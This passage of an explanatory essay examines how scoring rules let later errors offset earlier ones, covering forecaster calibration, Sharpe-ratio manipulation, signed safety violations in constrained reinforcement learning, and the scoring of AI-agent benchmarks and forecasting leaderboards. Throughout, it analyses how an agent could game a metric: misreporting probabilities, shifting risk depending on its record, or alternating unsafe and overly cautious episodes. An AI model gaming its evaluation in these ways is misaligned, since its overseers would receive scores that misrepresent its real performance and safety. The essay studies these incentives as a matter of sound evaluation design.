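The theorem describes how errors grow over long sequences, so it does not establish how much a forecaster could gain on a few dozen questions. It also depends on the sequential setting, in which the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that smooth calibration error is approximately truthful in the batch setting, where all forecasts come before any outcome.

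### From early doubts to calibration against any sequence

Statisticians and philosophers doubted calibration as a goal well before anyone measured truthfulness gaps. In *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (1983), Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg ranked well-calibrated forecasters by "refinement", or how well their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain has no refinement. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that a calibration score over a short run is improper because it gives forecasters an incentive to set aside what they know about a particular event and forecast the more predictable frequency of a larger class of events.

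In an example from Qiao and Valiant, a forecaster can cut total calibration error by about two thirds by misstating known probabilities. There are 1,000 events in ten runs of 100, with a probability of 10% in the first run, 20% in the second and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who states these probabilities ends with an error of about 30, because luck leaves an error in nearly every group of events given the same forecast. Saying 55% every time puts all the events in one group, where good and bad luck largely cancel, and the error is about 10. However, the expected Brier loss rises from 165 to about 248. The forecaster can choose 55% before seeing any outcome, so this is not a response to earlier errors, but it lowers the calibration error through the same kind of cancellation.

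In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about them. The sequence may come from an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster has to choose partly at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry the rest of the time, so the forecasts would never be calibrated.

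Qiao and Valiant outline a proof by Sergiu Hart that starts with a forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy. This forecaster can calculate the true probability of the next event and round it to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages. With that grid and a million events, rounding and luck together produce a total error on the order of 10,000, or about 1% per forecast. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that one randomised strategy does equally well against every opponent. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

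### Why calibration algorithms steer by the record

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) give a rule simple enough to apply by hand. For each value on a grid, the forecaster keeps a running gap, the number of events that happened minus the number the forecasts implied. This gap is the accumulated imbalance at that value with its sign reversed.

If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster states it. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring values where the lower one has had too many successes and the upper one too few. Such a pair always exists, because forecasts of 0% can never have too few successes and forecasts of 100% can never have too many. The forecaster then picks between them at random, favouring the one with the smaller gap.

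Suppose that it rained on 15 of 20 days with a forecast of 60%, three more than implied, and on 13 of 20 days with a forecast of 70%, one fewer than implied. The rule says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4. To see why, consider the sum of the squared gaps, which the forecaster wants to keep small. A new forecast changes it by roughly twice

(gap at the stated value) × (outcome − forecast)

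Rain makes the gap at 60% worse and the gap at 70% better, while a dry day does the opposite. With the probabilities above, the average of this product is

- if it rains: ¼ × 3 × 0.4 − ¾ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.075
- if it stays dry: −¼ × 3 × 0.6 + ¾ × 1 × 0.7 = 0.075

The result is the same in both cases, so the forecaster does not need to know which will occur. The result is also small because the two forecasts are close together, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Always saying 60% would give 1.2 after rain and −1.8 after a dry day, so the result would depend on the weather.

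An algorithm that must be calibrated on every possible sequence cannot rely on assumptions about the next event, since an opponent could make them false. It can use only the past record, so it makes each new error offset earlier ones. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the procedure keeps the track record from getting worse without predicting what comes next.

Qiao and Valiant studied how the opponent can block a cover-up, which they call "sidestepping". The opponent starts with fair coin tosses, and the forecaster gives each a 50% chance of heads. If more than half land heads, the opponent switches to a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, so that further forecasts of 50% only add to the excess. If fewer than half land heads, the opponent switches to a 25% coin. The next switch also depends on the sign of the latest error. For example, the opponent moves from 75% to either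 62.5% or 87.5%.

The opponent cannot do this indefinitely, because each switch halves the range of useful probabilities. Qiao and Valiant therefore prevent offsetting in a substantial share of the stages, but not all. That was enough to prove that some opponent can force a total error of the order of T^0.528 on any forecaster, the first improvement on the √T that plain coin tosses cause. Their work also shows that a forecaster can offset earlier errors only if later events let it err in the opposite direction.

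These examples led Haghtalab and colleagues to make truthfulness a separate requirement for calibration measures. They proposed a measure that is nearly truthful, and Gokul and colleagues later proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in the sequential setting. Gokul and colleagues describe the strategic forecaster as preferring a report that "repairs the accumulated imbalance".

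### Is it wrong to steer when you know nothing?

Foster and Hart's rule produces the same pattern of errors as a cover-up, but a forecaster can follow it without being dishonest. Foster and Hart point out that nobody can predict rain without assuming something about how the weather behaves. A forecaster who makes no such assumption has no private probability, and so cannot misreport one to offset earlier errors.

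The resulting forecasts can still be useful. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the chance of rain. If forecasts there are calibrated, the traveller can take an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%, without studying how local forecasters use their numbers. The same rule will work on a second visit, even if the weather has changed, because the forecaster keeps recalibrating.

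If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, a good calibration plot is weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart say that well-known forecasters' good calibration should therefore surprise nobody. One of their examples is the election and sports site FiveThirtyEight, where 9% of the 107,962 forecasts that gave a 10% chance came true. They do not suggest that such forecasters hedge on purpose, and they note that the forecasters are also tested with Brier scores. They think it would be interesting to check whether the forecasters' new errors tend to balance their old ones.

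The defence fails once the forecaster knows something about the next event. Suppose the forecaster with the 60% and 70% records learns for certain that tomorrow will be dry. Under the rule, the forecaster still gives a 60% chance of rain a quarter of the time and 70% otherwise, which gives an expected Brier loss of about 0.46. An honest forecast of 0% would have a Brier loss of zero, and the traveller who relied on it could leave the umbrella at home.

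## Where else can later results cancel earlier ones?

Like forecasters, fund managers and robots can offset earlier bad results with later ones. A fund manager who has had a bad year can improve a score that combines two years by taking more risk in the second. A robot that has broken a safety limit can bring its average back under the limit by being unusually careful afterwards. Fund managers may do this on purpose, but a learning robot can do it without aiming at the total.

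### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is a fund's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its excess returns. The excess return is the fund's return minus that of a safe investment such as a government bond, and the standard deviation measures how widely the excess returns vary. William Sharpe developed the ratio in 1966 to evaluate fund managers, and leaderboards of AI trading agents use it too. A fund whose excess returns average 9% with a standard deviation of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

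Leverage means investing with borrowed money. If a fund borrows as much as it owns, it doubles both its average excess return and its standard deviation, so its ratio stays at 0.6. A manager with no record therefore cannot improve the ratio by borrowing. Once part of the evaluation period has passed, leverage does affect the ratio, because it changes the size of the new returns relative to the old ones.

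Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially affect popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. Their earlier working paper, *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), derives the best leverage for a manager who already has a record. If the past average is positive, the manager should aim for

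future average = past average × (1 + 1/S_past²) ÷ (1 + 1/S_best²)

Here S_past is the Sharpe ratio so far and S_best is the highest ratio the manager can achieve from now on.

Let M be the average excess return over the whole period and Q the average of the squared excess returns. The variance is Q − M², so 1 + 1/S² equals Q ÷ M², and the manager maximizes S by minimizing Q ÷ M². Doubling future leverage doubles what the future returns add to M but quadruples what they add to Q. More leverage therefore helps only until the average squared excess return divided by the average excess return is the same in the future as in the past.

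Suppose the past average return is 2% and the past standard deviation is 15%. The average squared return is 0.02² + 0.15² = 0.0229, and dividing it by the average return of 0.02 gives 1.145. If the best future ratio of average return to standard deviation is 0.6, the average squared return divided by the average return is 3.78 times the future average return. The manager should therefore aim for a future average return of 1.145 ÷ 3.78, or about 30%. This target does not depend on how much of the period has passed, but the manager's potential gain does.

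The table uses the same best future ratio and past standard deviation, with 40% of the period over. It compares the best target with a steady 9%, which has a standard deviation of 15%.

| Past average | Best future target | Future standard deviation | Final ratio with a steady 9% | Final ratio with the best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | as high as possible | as high as possible | 0.289 | approaches 0.435 |
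| 2% | 30.3% | 50.5% | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| 6% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| 14% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 0.724 | 0.726 |

The manager is equally skilled in every row, and only the record differs. Adjusting the leverage makes almost no difference after a 14% average, but after a 2% average the manager should more than triple the risk. If the investor wanted a standard deviation of 15% and the manager knows it, the extra leverage is an offsetting error.

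When the past average is negative, more leverage always raises the ratio, because large new returns make the old losses small by comparison. A target of 30% already achieves most of the increase, lifting the final ratio from 0.289 to 0.401. The limit is 0.435, whether the past average was −2% or −20%. Goetzmann and colleagues point out that managers therefore have a reason to prefer volatile results early in the period, since they can become more cautious after good results and use leverage to recover from bad ones.

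### Planning for the whole year

*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) finds the same pattern in a manager who plans the whole year in advance. In the paper's simplest example, a stock has a 60% chance each quarter of rising 10% and a 40% chance of falling 10%, while cash earns nothing. The manager wants to average 2% a quarter with the least possible variance in the year-end total, which also gives the highest Sharpe ratio for the year.

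The best plan starts with 109% of the fund in the stock, so the manager borrows a little. The proportion falls to 79% after a gain in the first quarter and rises to 148% after a loss. After three losses in a row it reaches 314%. The stock's chances are the same every quarter, but the proportion changes because the manager has less left to earn by the end of the year after a good quarter and more after a bad one.

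Cvitanić and colleagues also consider a manager whose evaluation restarts every six months. This manager puts 103% of the fund in the stock at the start of the third quarter, whatever happened in the first two. But the fund's ratio over the full year falls from 0.421 to 0.403. If the stock's chances stay constant and the evaluation periods become very short, the manager holds a constant share of the fund in the stock.

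Evidence that real managers behave this way is mixed. Cvitanić and colleagues cite a study by Brown, Harlow and Starks of growth funds from 1980 to 1991. Of the funds below the median halfway through the year, 55% then increased their volatility by more than the typical fund. In a simulation of 3,000 funds that maximise their yearly Sharpe ratio and aim for a 9% return, the figure was 60%. However, one later study suggested that the original result came from a bias in its volatility estimates, and another did not find the pattern in different data. Managers who are behind may also take risks because investors tend to move money into funds that finish the year well.

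Taking more risk after a loss can suit an investor who only wants to reach a year-end target with little variance. But many models assume that investors have power utility, which means their attitude to risk depends on the proportion of their wealth at stake. In this example, an investor with power utility would hold the same share of stock all year, so a manager who doubled it after a loss would improve the ratio by taking more risk than the investor wants.

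### Why unusually high returns can lower the ratio

A fund that beats the safe rate by 8%, 10%, 12% and then 50% over four years has an average excess return of 20% and a standard deviation of 17.4%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. If the manager had thrown away most of the final year's profit and reported 10%, the average would have fallen to 10% and the standard deviation to 1.4%. The ratio would have risen to 7.1, although the investors would have been much poorer.

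When risk is measured by standard deviation, a surprising gain counts as risk, just like a surprising loss. Raising one return slightly improves the fund's ratio of average return to standard deviation only if that return is below a threshold, the average squared return divided by the average return. This threshold is 1/S standard deviations above the mean, where S is the fund's ratio. Profit beyond it raises the standard deviation by a larger percentage than it raises the average.

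Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 maximizes that ratio by giving up whatever it earns beyond 1.54 standard deviations above its monthly mean, which costs it 5% of its return. If the evaluator uses annual returns, the fund should give up everything above a point 1.14 standard deviations *below* the annual mean, which costs it about 60% of its return.

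The annual figure is so extreme because the average annual return is about twelve times the monthly one, while the standard deviation is only about three and a half times as large. The annual ratio is therefore about 2.1, and the threshold starts closer to the mean. Each trim makes the remaining returns steadier, which raises the ratio and lowers the threshold further. If annual returns follow a bell curve, the fund ends up trimming its returns in about seven years out of eight.

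Managers can give up possible high returns by selling call options, which pay them a fee now in exchange for any gain above an agreed price. In one of Goetzmann and colleagues' examples, a fund that only holds a stock index has a ratio of 0.631. The fund can raise the ratio to 0.731, without any skill at picking investments, by selling calls on about 84% of its holding at an agreed price close to the current one.

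The fund can sell these options before it has a record, so selling them is not necessarily an offsetting error. But how high a return must be before it lowers the fund's score depends on the fund's other returns. The 50% year that lowered the score of the steady record above would raise the score of a poor and erratic one.

Goetzmann and colleagues also showed that the Sharpe ratio can badly understate good results. They imagined an analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do better than the others, buys the better half and bets against the rest. On market data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy would have made money every year in every industry, with typical returns between 20% and 140%. Yet its Sharpe ratio would have been only about 2.5 in some industries, because the gains varied so much in size.

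### The differential Sharpe ratio

An agent learning to trade needs feedback before the end of the year. The differential Sharpe ratio provides this by estimating how much each new return changes a running Sharpe ratio. John Moody and Matthew Saffell used it to train trading agents in the late 1990s. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) describes the differential Sharpe ratio as a stepwise reward that approximates the Sharpe ratio of the final strategy.

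If m is the running average of past returns and q the running average of their squares, the reward for a new return R is

D = [q(R − m) − ½m(R² − q)] ÷ (q − m²)^(3/2)

The reward depends on the agent's record through m and q, so the same return can receive different rewards. When m is positive, the reward peaks at R = q/m and falls for larger returns. For an agent with an average return of 14% and a standard deviation of 15%, the peak is at 30%, so a return of 40% receives about the same reward as one of 20%. For an agent with an average of 2% and the same standard deviation, the peak is at 115%, so a return of 40% receives a much higher reward than one of 20%.

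When m is negative, the reward has no peak, because the term containing R² adds to it instead of reducing it. A coin toss between gaining 20% and losing 20% then has a higher expected reward than a certain return of zero, whereas it has a lower one when m is positive. An agent that can observe m and q can therefore learn to gamble when its record is bad, much as a forecaster who tracks the accumulated imbalance can learn which way to misreport.

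### A measure that adds up period by period

In 2007 Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a measure that removes these incentives. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, writes it as

Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − γ)Δt] × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) ÷ (1 + r_safe,ₜ))^(1 − γ)]

There are T periods, each Δt years long. The fund's return in period t is rₜ, and r_safe,ₜ is the return on a safe investment. The evaluator chooses γ, which sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. Goetzmann and colleagues set γ to 2 or 3 in their examples, and the fund-rating company Morningstar uses 3 in a very similar measure.

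With γ = 3, the evaluator divides the fund's growth in each period by the growth of the safe investment and raises the result to the power −2, so a lower number is better. The evaluator then averages these numbers and converts the average into the steady yearly return that would have earned the same score. Goetzmann and colleagues say the measure looks like an average of power utility over the return history.

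If the safe return was zero, the four terms for the fund that earned 8%, 10%, 12% and 50% are 0.857, 0.826, 0.797 and 0.444, and Θ is 15.6%. If the manager throws away profit so that the final return is 10%, the last term rises to 0.826 and Θ falls to 9.5%. The Sharpe ratio ranked the record with the 10% final return higher.

The logarithm and the factors around it do not change the order of two finished records of equal length, so ranking them by Θ is the same as ranking them by a sum of per-period terms, which meets the additivity condition. A manager who wants the highest expected sum has no reason to take more risk after a loss. With Cvitanić and colleagues' stock and γ = 3, the manager does best by putting about 67% of the fund in the stock every quarter, regardless of earlier results.

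This argument applies exactly when the evaluator rewards the sum itself. If the manager maximises the expected value of Θ, the logarithm makes the objective nonlinear in the total, and the record can again have some influence.

The measure also removes the advantage of extreme leverage. Maillard shows that if the logarithms of the returns follow a bell curve, the penalty for risk is γ/2 times the variance. With γ = 3, the penalty is about 3.4 percentage points a year for a standard deviation of 15% and about 38 for one of 50.5%. The manager who raised the target from 9% to 30.3% to repair a Sharpe ratio would therefore lower Θ from about 5.6% to −8%.

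Rare disasters are harder for the measure to account for, because it uses only the returns that occurred. A manager can sell insurance against a market crash and collect steady fees for years before the crash comes. Maillard generated returns with different chances of extreme losses and found that Θ penalises these losses only lightly at ordinary volatility. With γ = 3 and a monthly standard deviation of 6%, the penalty for risk rose by about 3%, from 0.54 to 0.56 percentage points a month, when large losses were noticeably more common than large gains.

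### Why managers can still game their pay

Even a sound performance measure does not settle how an investor should pay a manager. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's results without knowing how they were produced.

Suppose the unskilled manager has $100 and wants to show a 10% gain over the safe rate. The manager sells 110 options at 9.1 cents each, and each option pays its buyer $1 if the stock market falls below a certain level. The sales bring in $10, so the fund now holds $110, just enough to pay the buyers. The fund loses everything if the market falls below that level and gains 10% otherwise. Because buyers pay at least the fair price for the options, the chance of losing everything is at most 1 in 11.

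A manager can multiply the fund's return by x in one period with a probability of at least 1/x. The manager can therefore show an excess return of 10% for five years in a row with a probability of at least 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. Over those years, the record is identical to that of someone who really earns 10% more every year.

Hedge funds typically charge 1% or 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any excess return. Foster and Young prove that if a contract never makes the manager pay for losses, the imitator's expected fee per dollar of expected return is at least as high as the skilled manager's. Their later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), shows that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions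 and strategies.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* notes that some performance measures, by contrast, cannot be manipulated. The two results are compatible because a score can fall much further than a manager's pay. If a fund loses everything, its growth factor is zero and Θ with γ = 3 falls to minus infinity, so no earlier success can make up for the loss. The manager's pay for that year, however, may fall only to zero. An investor who ranks managers by Θ but pays only for good results applies a second formula to the score, which can reward gambling again.

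A bonus on gains alone also encourages risk. If a fund gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next, the manager can collect a 6% bonus for the first year and keep all of it after the second. Counting only increases in harm, with no credit for reductions, discourages risk instead.

### Two ways to add up safety violations

Researchers who train robots often want them to complete a task while keeping some quantity, such as collisions or time spent off the track, below a limit. They model this as a constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more such limits added. The agent usually learns over many episodes, or attempts at the task, and chooses a policy at the start of each one. The violation is the expected amount of the limited quantity under that policy, minus the limit.

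Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to total the violations over K episodes:

signed violation = Σ (cost in episode k − limit)

positive-part violation = Σ max(0, cost in episode k − limit)

If one episode is 3 over the limit and the next is 3 under it, the total signed violation is 0 and the total positive-part violation is 3. Like the count of the factory's faulty parts, the positive-part total never falls, because each episode adds zero or more to it. With several limits, Efroni and colleagues total the violations of each limit separately and report the largest total, so being under one limit never offsets exceeding another.

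Efroni and colleagues point out that a small signed violation allows "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for having crashed into a wall in the previous one. They describe an algorithm that alternates between unsafe and overly safe policies. It can earn more than the best safe policy in the unsafe episodes and earns less in the others, so it can match that policy's total reward and have a signed violation of zero, although it is unsafe in every second episode.

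### How an algorithm can alternate without planning to

Many practical algorithms keep the cost down by subtracting weight × cost from the reward. The agent chooses the best policy for that weight, and the algorithm then raises the weight if the cost was above the limit or lowers it if the cost was below. Researchers call this a Lagrangian approach. It is popular because the agent then faces an ordinary problem without a limit, which is much easier to solve.

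Suppose a robot can drive fast, with a reward of 10 and a cost 3 above the limit, or slowly, with a reward of 4 and a cost 3 below the limit. The algorithm subtracts λ × (cost − limit) from the reward, so driving fast scores 10 − 3λ and driving slowly scores 4 + 3λ. Driving fast therefore scores higher whenever λ is below 1. After each episode, the algorithm adds 0.2 × (cost − limit) to λ.

If the price starts at 0.8, the robot drives fast and the price rises to 1.4. The robot then drives slowly and the price returns to 0.8. This cycle repeats forever. After every two episodes, the total signed violation is back to zero, but the total positive-part violation has grown by 3.

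The price in this example always equals 0.8 plus 0.2 times the signed violation so far, so it is a running record, like the forecaster's accumulated imbalance. A signed guarantee is the natural one for this kind of algorithm because a proof that the price stays within bounds also proves that the signed violation does. The price doesn't show how many separate violations went into the total.

The algorithm doesn't have to try to balance its record. It picks the best policy at the current price, and the overly cautious episodes result from the price adjustment. Cancellation is mainly a property of the guarantee, which limits a sum in which positive and negative errors can cancel. An algorithm can satisfy such a guarantee whether or not its errors alternate between positive and negative.

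An agent whose end goal was a low signed violation could cancel errors on purpose. After driving slowly once, it would have 3 units of slack to use for driving fast. Some learning algorithms do something similar by design. Efroni and colleagues describe "conservative" methods, which must never fall behind an existing policy in total performance. These methods first follow that policy to build up a budget, then use the budget to try new actions.

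Positive-part violation can also miss costs above the limit, because it uses expected costs. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to drive fast or slowly, its expected cost is exactly at the limit every time. Its positive-part violation is therefore zero, even though it drives fast in about half of the episodes, as the alternating robot does. To rule this out, an evaluator has to count the costs that actually occur or limit the chance of a bad episode.

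### Learning without cancellation

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for an agent that starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or how its actions affect the world. Before each episode, two of the algorithms use linear programming to find the best policy that appears to satisfy the limits. They violate a limit only when their estimates are wrong, and the estimates improve with experience. Efroni and colleagues proved that the positive-part violation of these two algorithms grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

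The other two algorithms use a penalty for violations. For these, Efroni and colleagues could prove only that the signed violation grows this slowly, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. The question mattered because engineers prefer penalties in large problems, where linear programming takes a lot of computation.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost, so it can settle on a compromise instead of jumping between extremes. In the driving example, the robot would choose its chance of driving fast so as to maximise

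expected reward − 2.5 × (price + 0.2 × excess cost)²

Here the excess cost is the expected cost minus the limit, and the penalty is zero if the bracket is negative. At a price of 0.8, the best choice is to drive fast with probability 2/3. This puts the expected cost 1 above the limit, so the price rises to 1. At that price, the best choice is to drive fast with probability 1/2, which puts the expected cost exactly at the limit. The price and the policy then stop changing, so the total positive-part violation stays at 1 however many episodes follow.

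In the full algorithm, the agent must learn the costs as it goes. It begins by repeating a policy its designers already know is safe, such as driving a race car slowly down the middle of the track, until its estimates are good enough. Müller and colleagues prove that the positive-part violation then grows roughly in proportion to √K. This bound also limits the number of episodes with large violations. If the total violation is 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 200 of them can have exceeded the limit by 0.5 or more.

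The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues does not need a known safe policy, although one must exist. It updates the policy and the penalty for violations together in small steps, so each episode takes little computation. On their own, such updates tend to circle around the best safe policy, and only their average gets close to it. To counter this, the algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which discourages sudden switches between extremes. It also shrinks the old penalty slightly before each update, so that past violations gradually lose their influence.

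Müller and colleagues prove that, with these changes, positive-part violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They describe this as the first such guarantee for an algorithm of this type. They also mention an algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues that achieves a similar result, but its running time grows exponentially. Müller and colleagues' proof covers problems with a limited number of states and actions, not the large neural networks that engineers often train with the same basic method.

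They also tested the algorithm in simple simulated environments. Its positive-part violation levelled off, as the theory predicts, while the versions without the two changes kept breaking the limits. Other researchers have seen the same swings when training larger systems, so the cancellation that the weaker guarantees allow also happens in practice.

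## What do agent benchmarks and leaderboards reward?

Most benchmarks for AI agents count successes or average separate scores, so a second error cannot cancel a first. Some of them let a good result make up for a bad one, which gives an agent no reason to do worse on purpose but can change how much risk is worth taking on the next task. Leaderboards are a bigger problem when entrants care only about their rank, because a forecaster may then have a better chance of winning by reporting a probability it does not believe.

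### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns unfamiliar rules. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal. Each game is a series of levels, and a player must solve one level to reach the next.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a score based on the number of actions an agent needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the first-time human players who solved it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. The agent's score on a level it solves is

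level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. An unsolved level scores zero. The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions because an agent that needs twice as many would otherwise still score 0.5.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 has 5/15. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the total weight of the levels the agent solved. An agent that solves only the first four levels can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

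The paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The official scorer follows the text. ARC Prize's documentation states that a level can earn at most 1.15, and *OPINE-World* (2026), *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) all give the scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring. An agent therefore earns the full bonus by using about 7% fewer actions than the human.

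### How far one level can make up for another

Suppose an agent takes twice as many actions as the human on level 3 of a five-level game.

| Level 3 | Other levels | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human's actions | Same as the human | 85% |
| Twice the human's actions | Full bonus on all four | 97% |
| Unsolved | Full bonus on levels 1 and 2, levels 4 and 5 never reached | 20% |

Efficient play elsewhere recovers 12 of the 15 lost points. It would recover all 15 under the formula as printed in the paper, so how much an agent can make up for a bad level depends on where the formula places the square.

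An agent that earns the full bonus on the other four levels can still reach 100% after using up to 58% more actions than the human on level 3, but only about 20% more on level 5. On level 1 or 2, it can make up for any number of extra actions, as long as it solves the level before the official test cuts it off at five times the human count. Bonuses on other levels can't make up for a level the agent fails to solve.

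A deliberate error never helps the agent, because wasted actions lower its score for that level and cannot raise its score for any other. Under the squared-bias penalty, by contrast, a forecaster can offset earlier errors with later ones.

The record can still affect how an agent should play, because the game score stops rising at 100%. Suppose the agent reaches level 5 and can either take a sure route with a level score of 0.7 or try a shortcut with an 80% chance of scoring 1.15 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.25. If it matched the human on the first four levels, the sure route gives a game score of 90% and the shortcut averages 95%. If it earned the full bonus on those levels, the sure route gives 100% and the shortcut averages 97%. An agent with the full bonus should therefore take the sure route, since its earlier efficiency makes up for the extra actions.

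Taking more actions early can also be worthwhile because the agent may learn something that improves its later play, a reason unrelated to the record. Doubling the human's action count on level 1 lowers the score by only 5 points. If the extra experiments teach the agent a rule that keeps it from doubling the count on level 5, they prevent a 25-point loss. An agent that explores because it expects this benefit is not making an offsetting error.

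### Why the foundation scores each level separately

A simpler score would compare the agent's total actions in a game with the human total. The foundation rejected this partly because long levels would dominate the score. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would outweigh the whole of level 1. A single total would also hide where the agent is weak. Finally, the foundation did not want agents to waste actions on some levels just because they were "still 'under budget'" for the game.

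In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs that predict how each game behaves. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system finished each of the 25 public games in fewer actions than the human baseline. It would have received full marks in every game if each game's levels had shared one action budget. Under the official scoring, only 19 games reached the maximum, because in each of the other six at least one level took too many actions for bonuses on other levels to offset.

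The bonus was added in April 2026. Before then, a level could earn at most 100%, so efficient play on one level could not make up for waste on another. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that some people beat the human baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level and still finished below 100% because of one poor level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the higher cap to 14 April, when the baseline also changed from the second-best human to the median. According to ARC Prize, the toolkit release of the same day also introduced the limit based on completed levels. The new baseline and the bonus together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the bonus again lets efficient play on one level make up for a little waste on another, which separate scoring had prevented.

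Without any cap, very high scores on a few levels could offset many failures. An agent that found a 2-action exploit for a 20-action level would score 100 on that level instead of 1.15. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the ARC-AGI-3 scoring to another set of puzzles and reports results with and without the caps. Over the first five levels of each game, Claude Fable 5 had the best capped score, 36.4, where matching human players on every level earns 100. GPT-6 Astra Pro came third with 29.8. With both caps removed, Claude Fable 5's score rose to 156.3 and GPT-6 Astra Pro's rose to 224.1, the highest of any model. Yet each of the two had solved less than a quarter of all the levels in the test.

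An agent on the official test has little reason to think about how it is scored. It is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not that its actions are counted. ARC Prize also blocks entrants from reading their scorecards during a competition run, though they can read them in ordinary use.

### Streams of tasks

StreamBench, released in 2024, tests whether language-model agents improve with experience. It gives an agent a long sequence of tasks, such as database queries or medical diagnoses, and reports after each answer whether it was correct. The final score is the average over the sequence. LifelongAgentBench, a successor, reports the share of tasks the agent completes.

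The agent in StreamBench could easily count its own mistakes, but a wrong answer to task 50 cannot cancel a wrong answer to task 10. The agent might gain by trying an uncertain answer early and learning from the feedback. As with exploration in ARC-AGI-3, this helps only by improving later answers, and it would be equally useful to an agent that had made no mistakes.

Han and colleagues also tested their system on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in browser games. GameWorld has two additive scores. One is the share of tasks completed. The other averages the furthest progress the agent made in each task, so a later setback within a task cannot reduce it.

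AI GameStore, another benchmark they used, has a more unusual aggregate score. It divides the agent's result in each game by the human median, multiplies by 100 and takes the geometric mean over ten games. Scores of 50 in one game and 200 in another have the same effect on the mean as 100 in both, so a good game can fully make up for a bad one. But as with an exponential formula, the results so far multiply every possible final score by the same factor, so an agent maximizing its expected score can ignore them.

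### Forecasting leaderboards

ForecastBench ranks language models and people by their average Brier score on questions about future events, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. The adjustment allows comparison between entrants who answered different questions. It doesn't change which forecast is best to give, as long as one entrant's answers barely affect the difficulty estimates. To get a good average, a model should report its true probability each time, as in FutureSim.

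Prophet Arena reports each model's average Brier score and its average return from simulated bets based on its forecasts. It places a separate, equal bet on each event, so earlier losses do not change the value of the next bet. The return is a less exact test of honesty than the Brier score, because two different forecasts can lead to the same bet.

In the AI forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus, a prediction platform, each bot receives a peer score on every question, which compares the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome with the other entrants' average. A bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total peer score, or zero if that total is negative.

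A bot's question scores are added together and the total is then squared, so the benefit of a gamble depends on the bot's current total. Suppose one question remains, and a bot can choose between a certain gain of 1 point and an even chance of gaining or losing 15. With a total of 5, the certain point gives a square of 36, while the gamble gives an average of 250. With a total of 200, the certain point gives 40,401 and the gamble 40,225. A bot near zero therefore has reason to make extreme forecasts, while one with a large lead over the average does better with the safe point, but neither can cancel an old error with a new one.

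### Businesses and trading accounts

In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and can check its bank balance. The current version ranks models by how much money they have after a simulated year.

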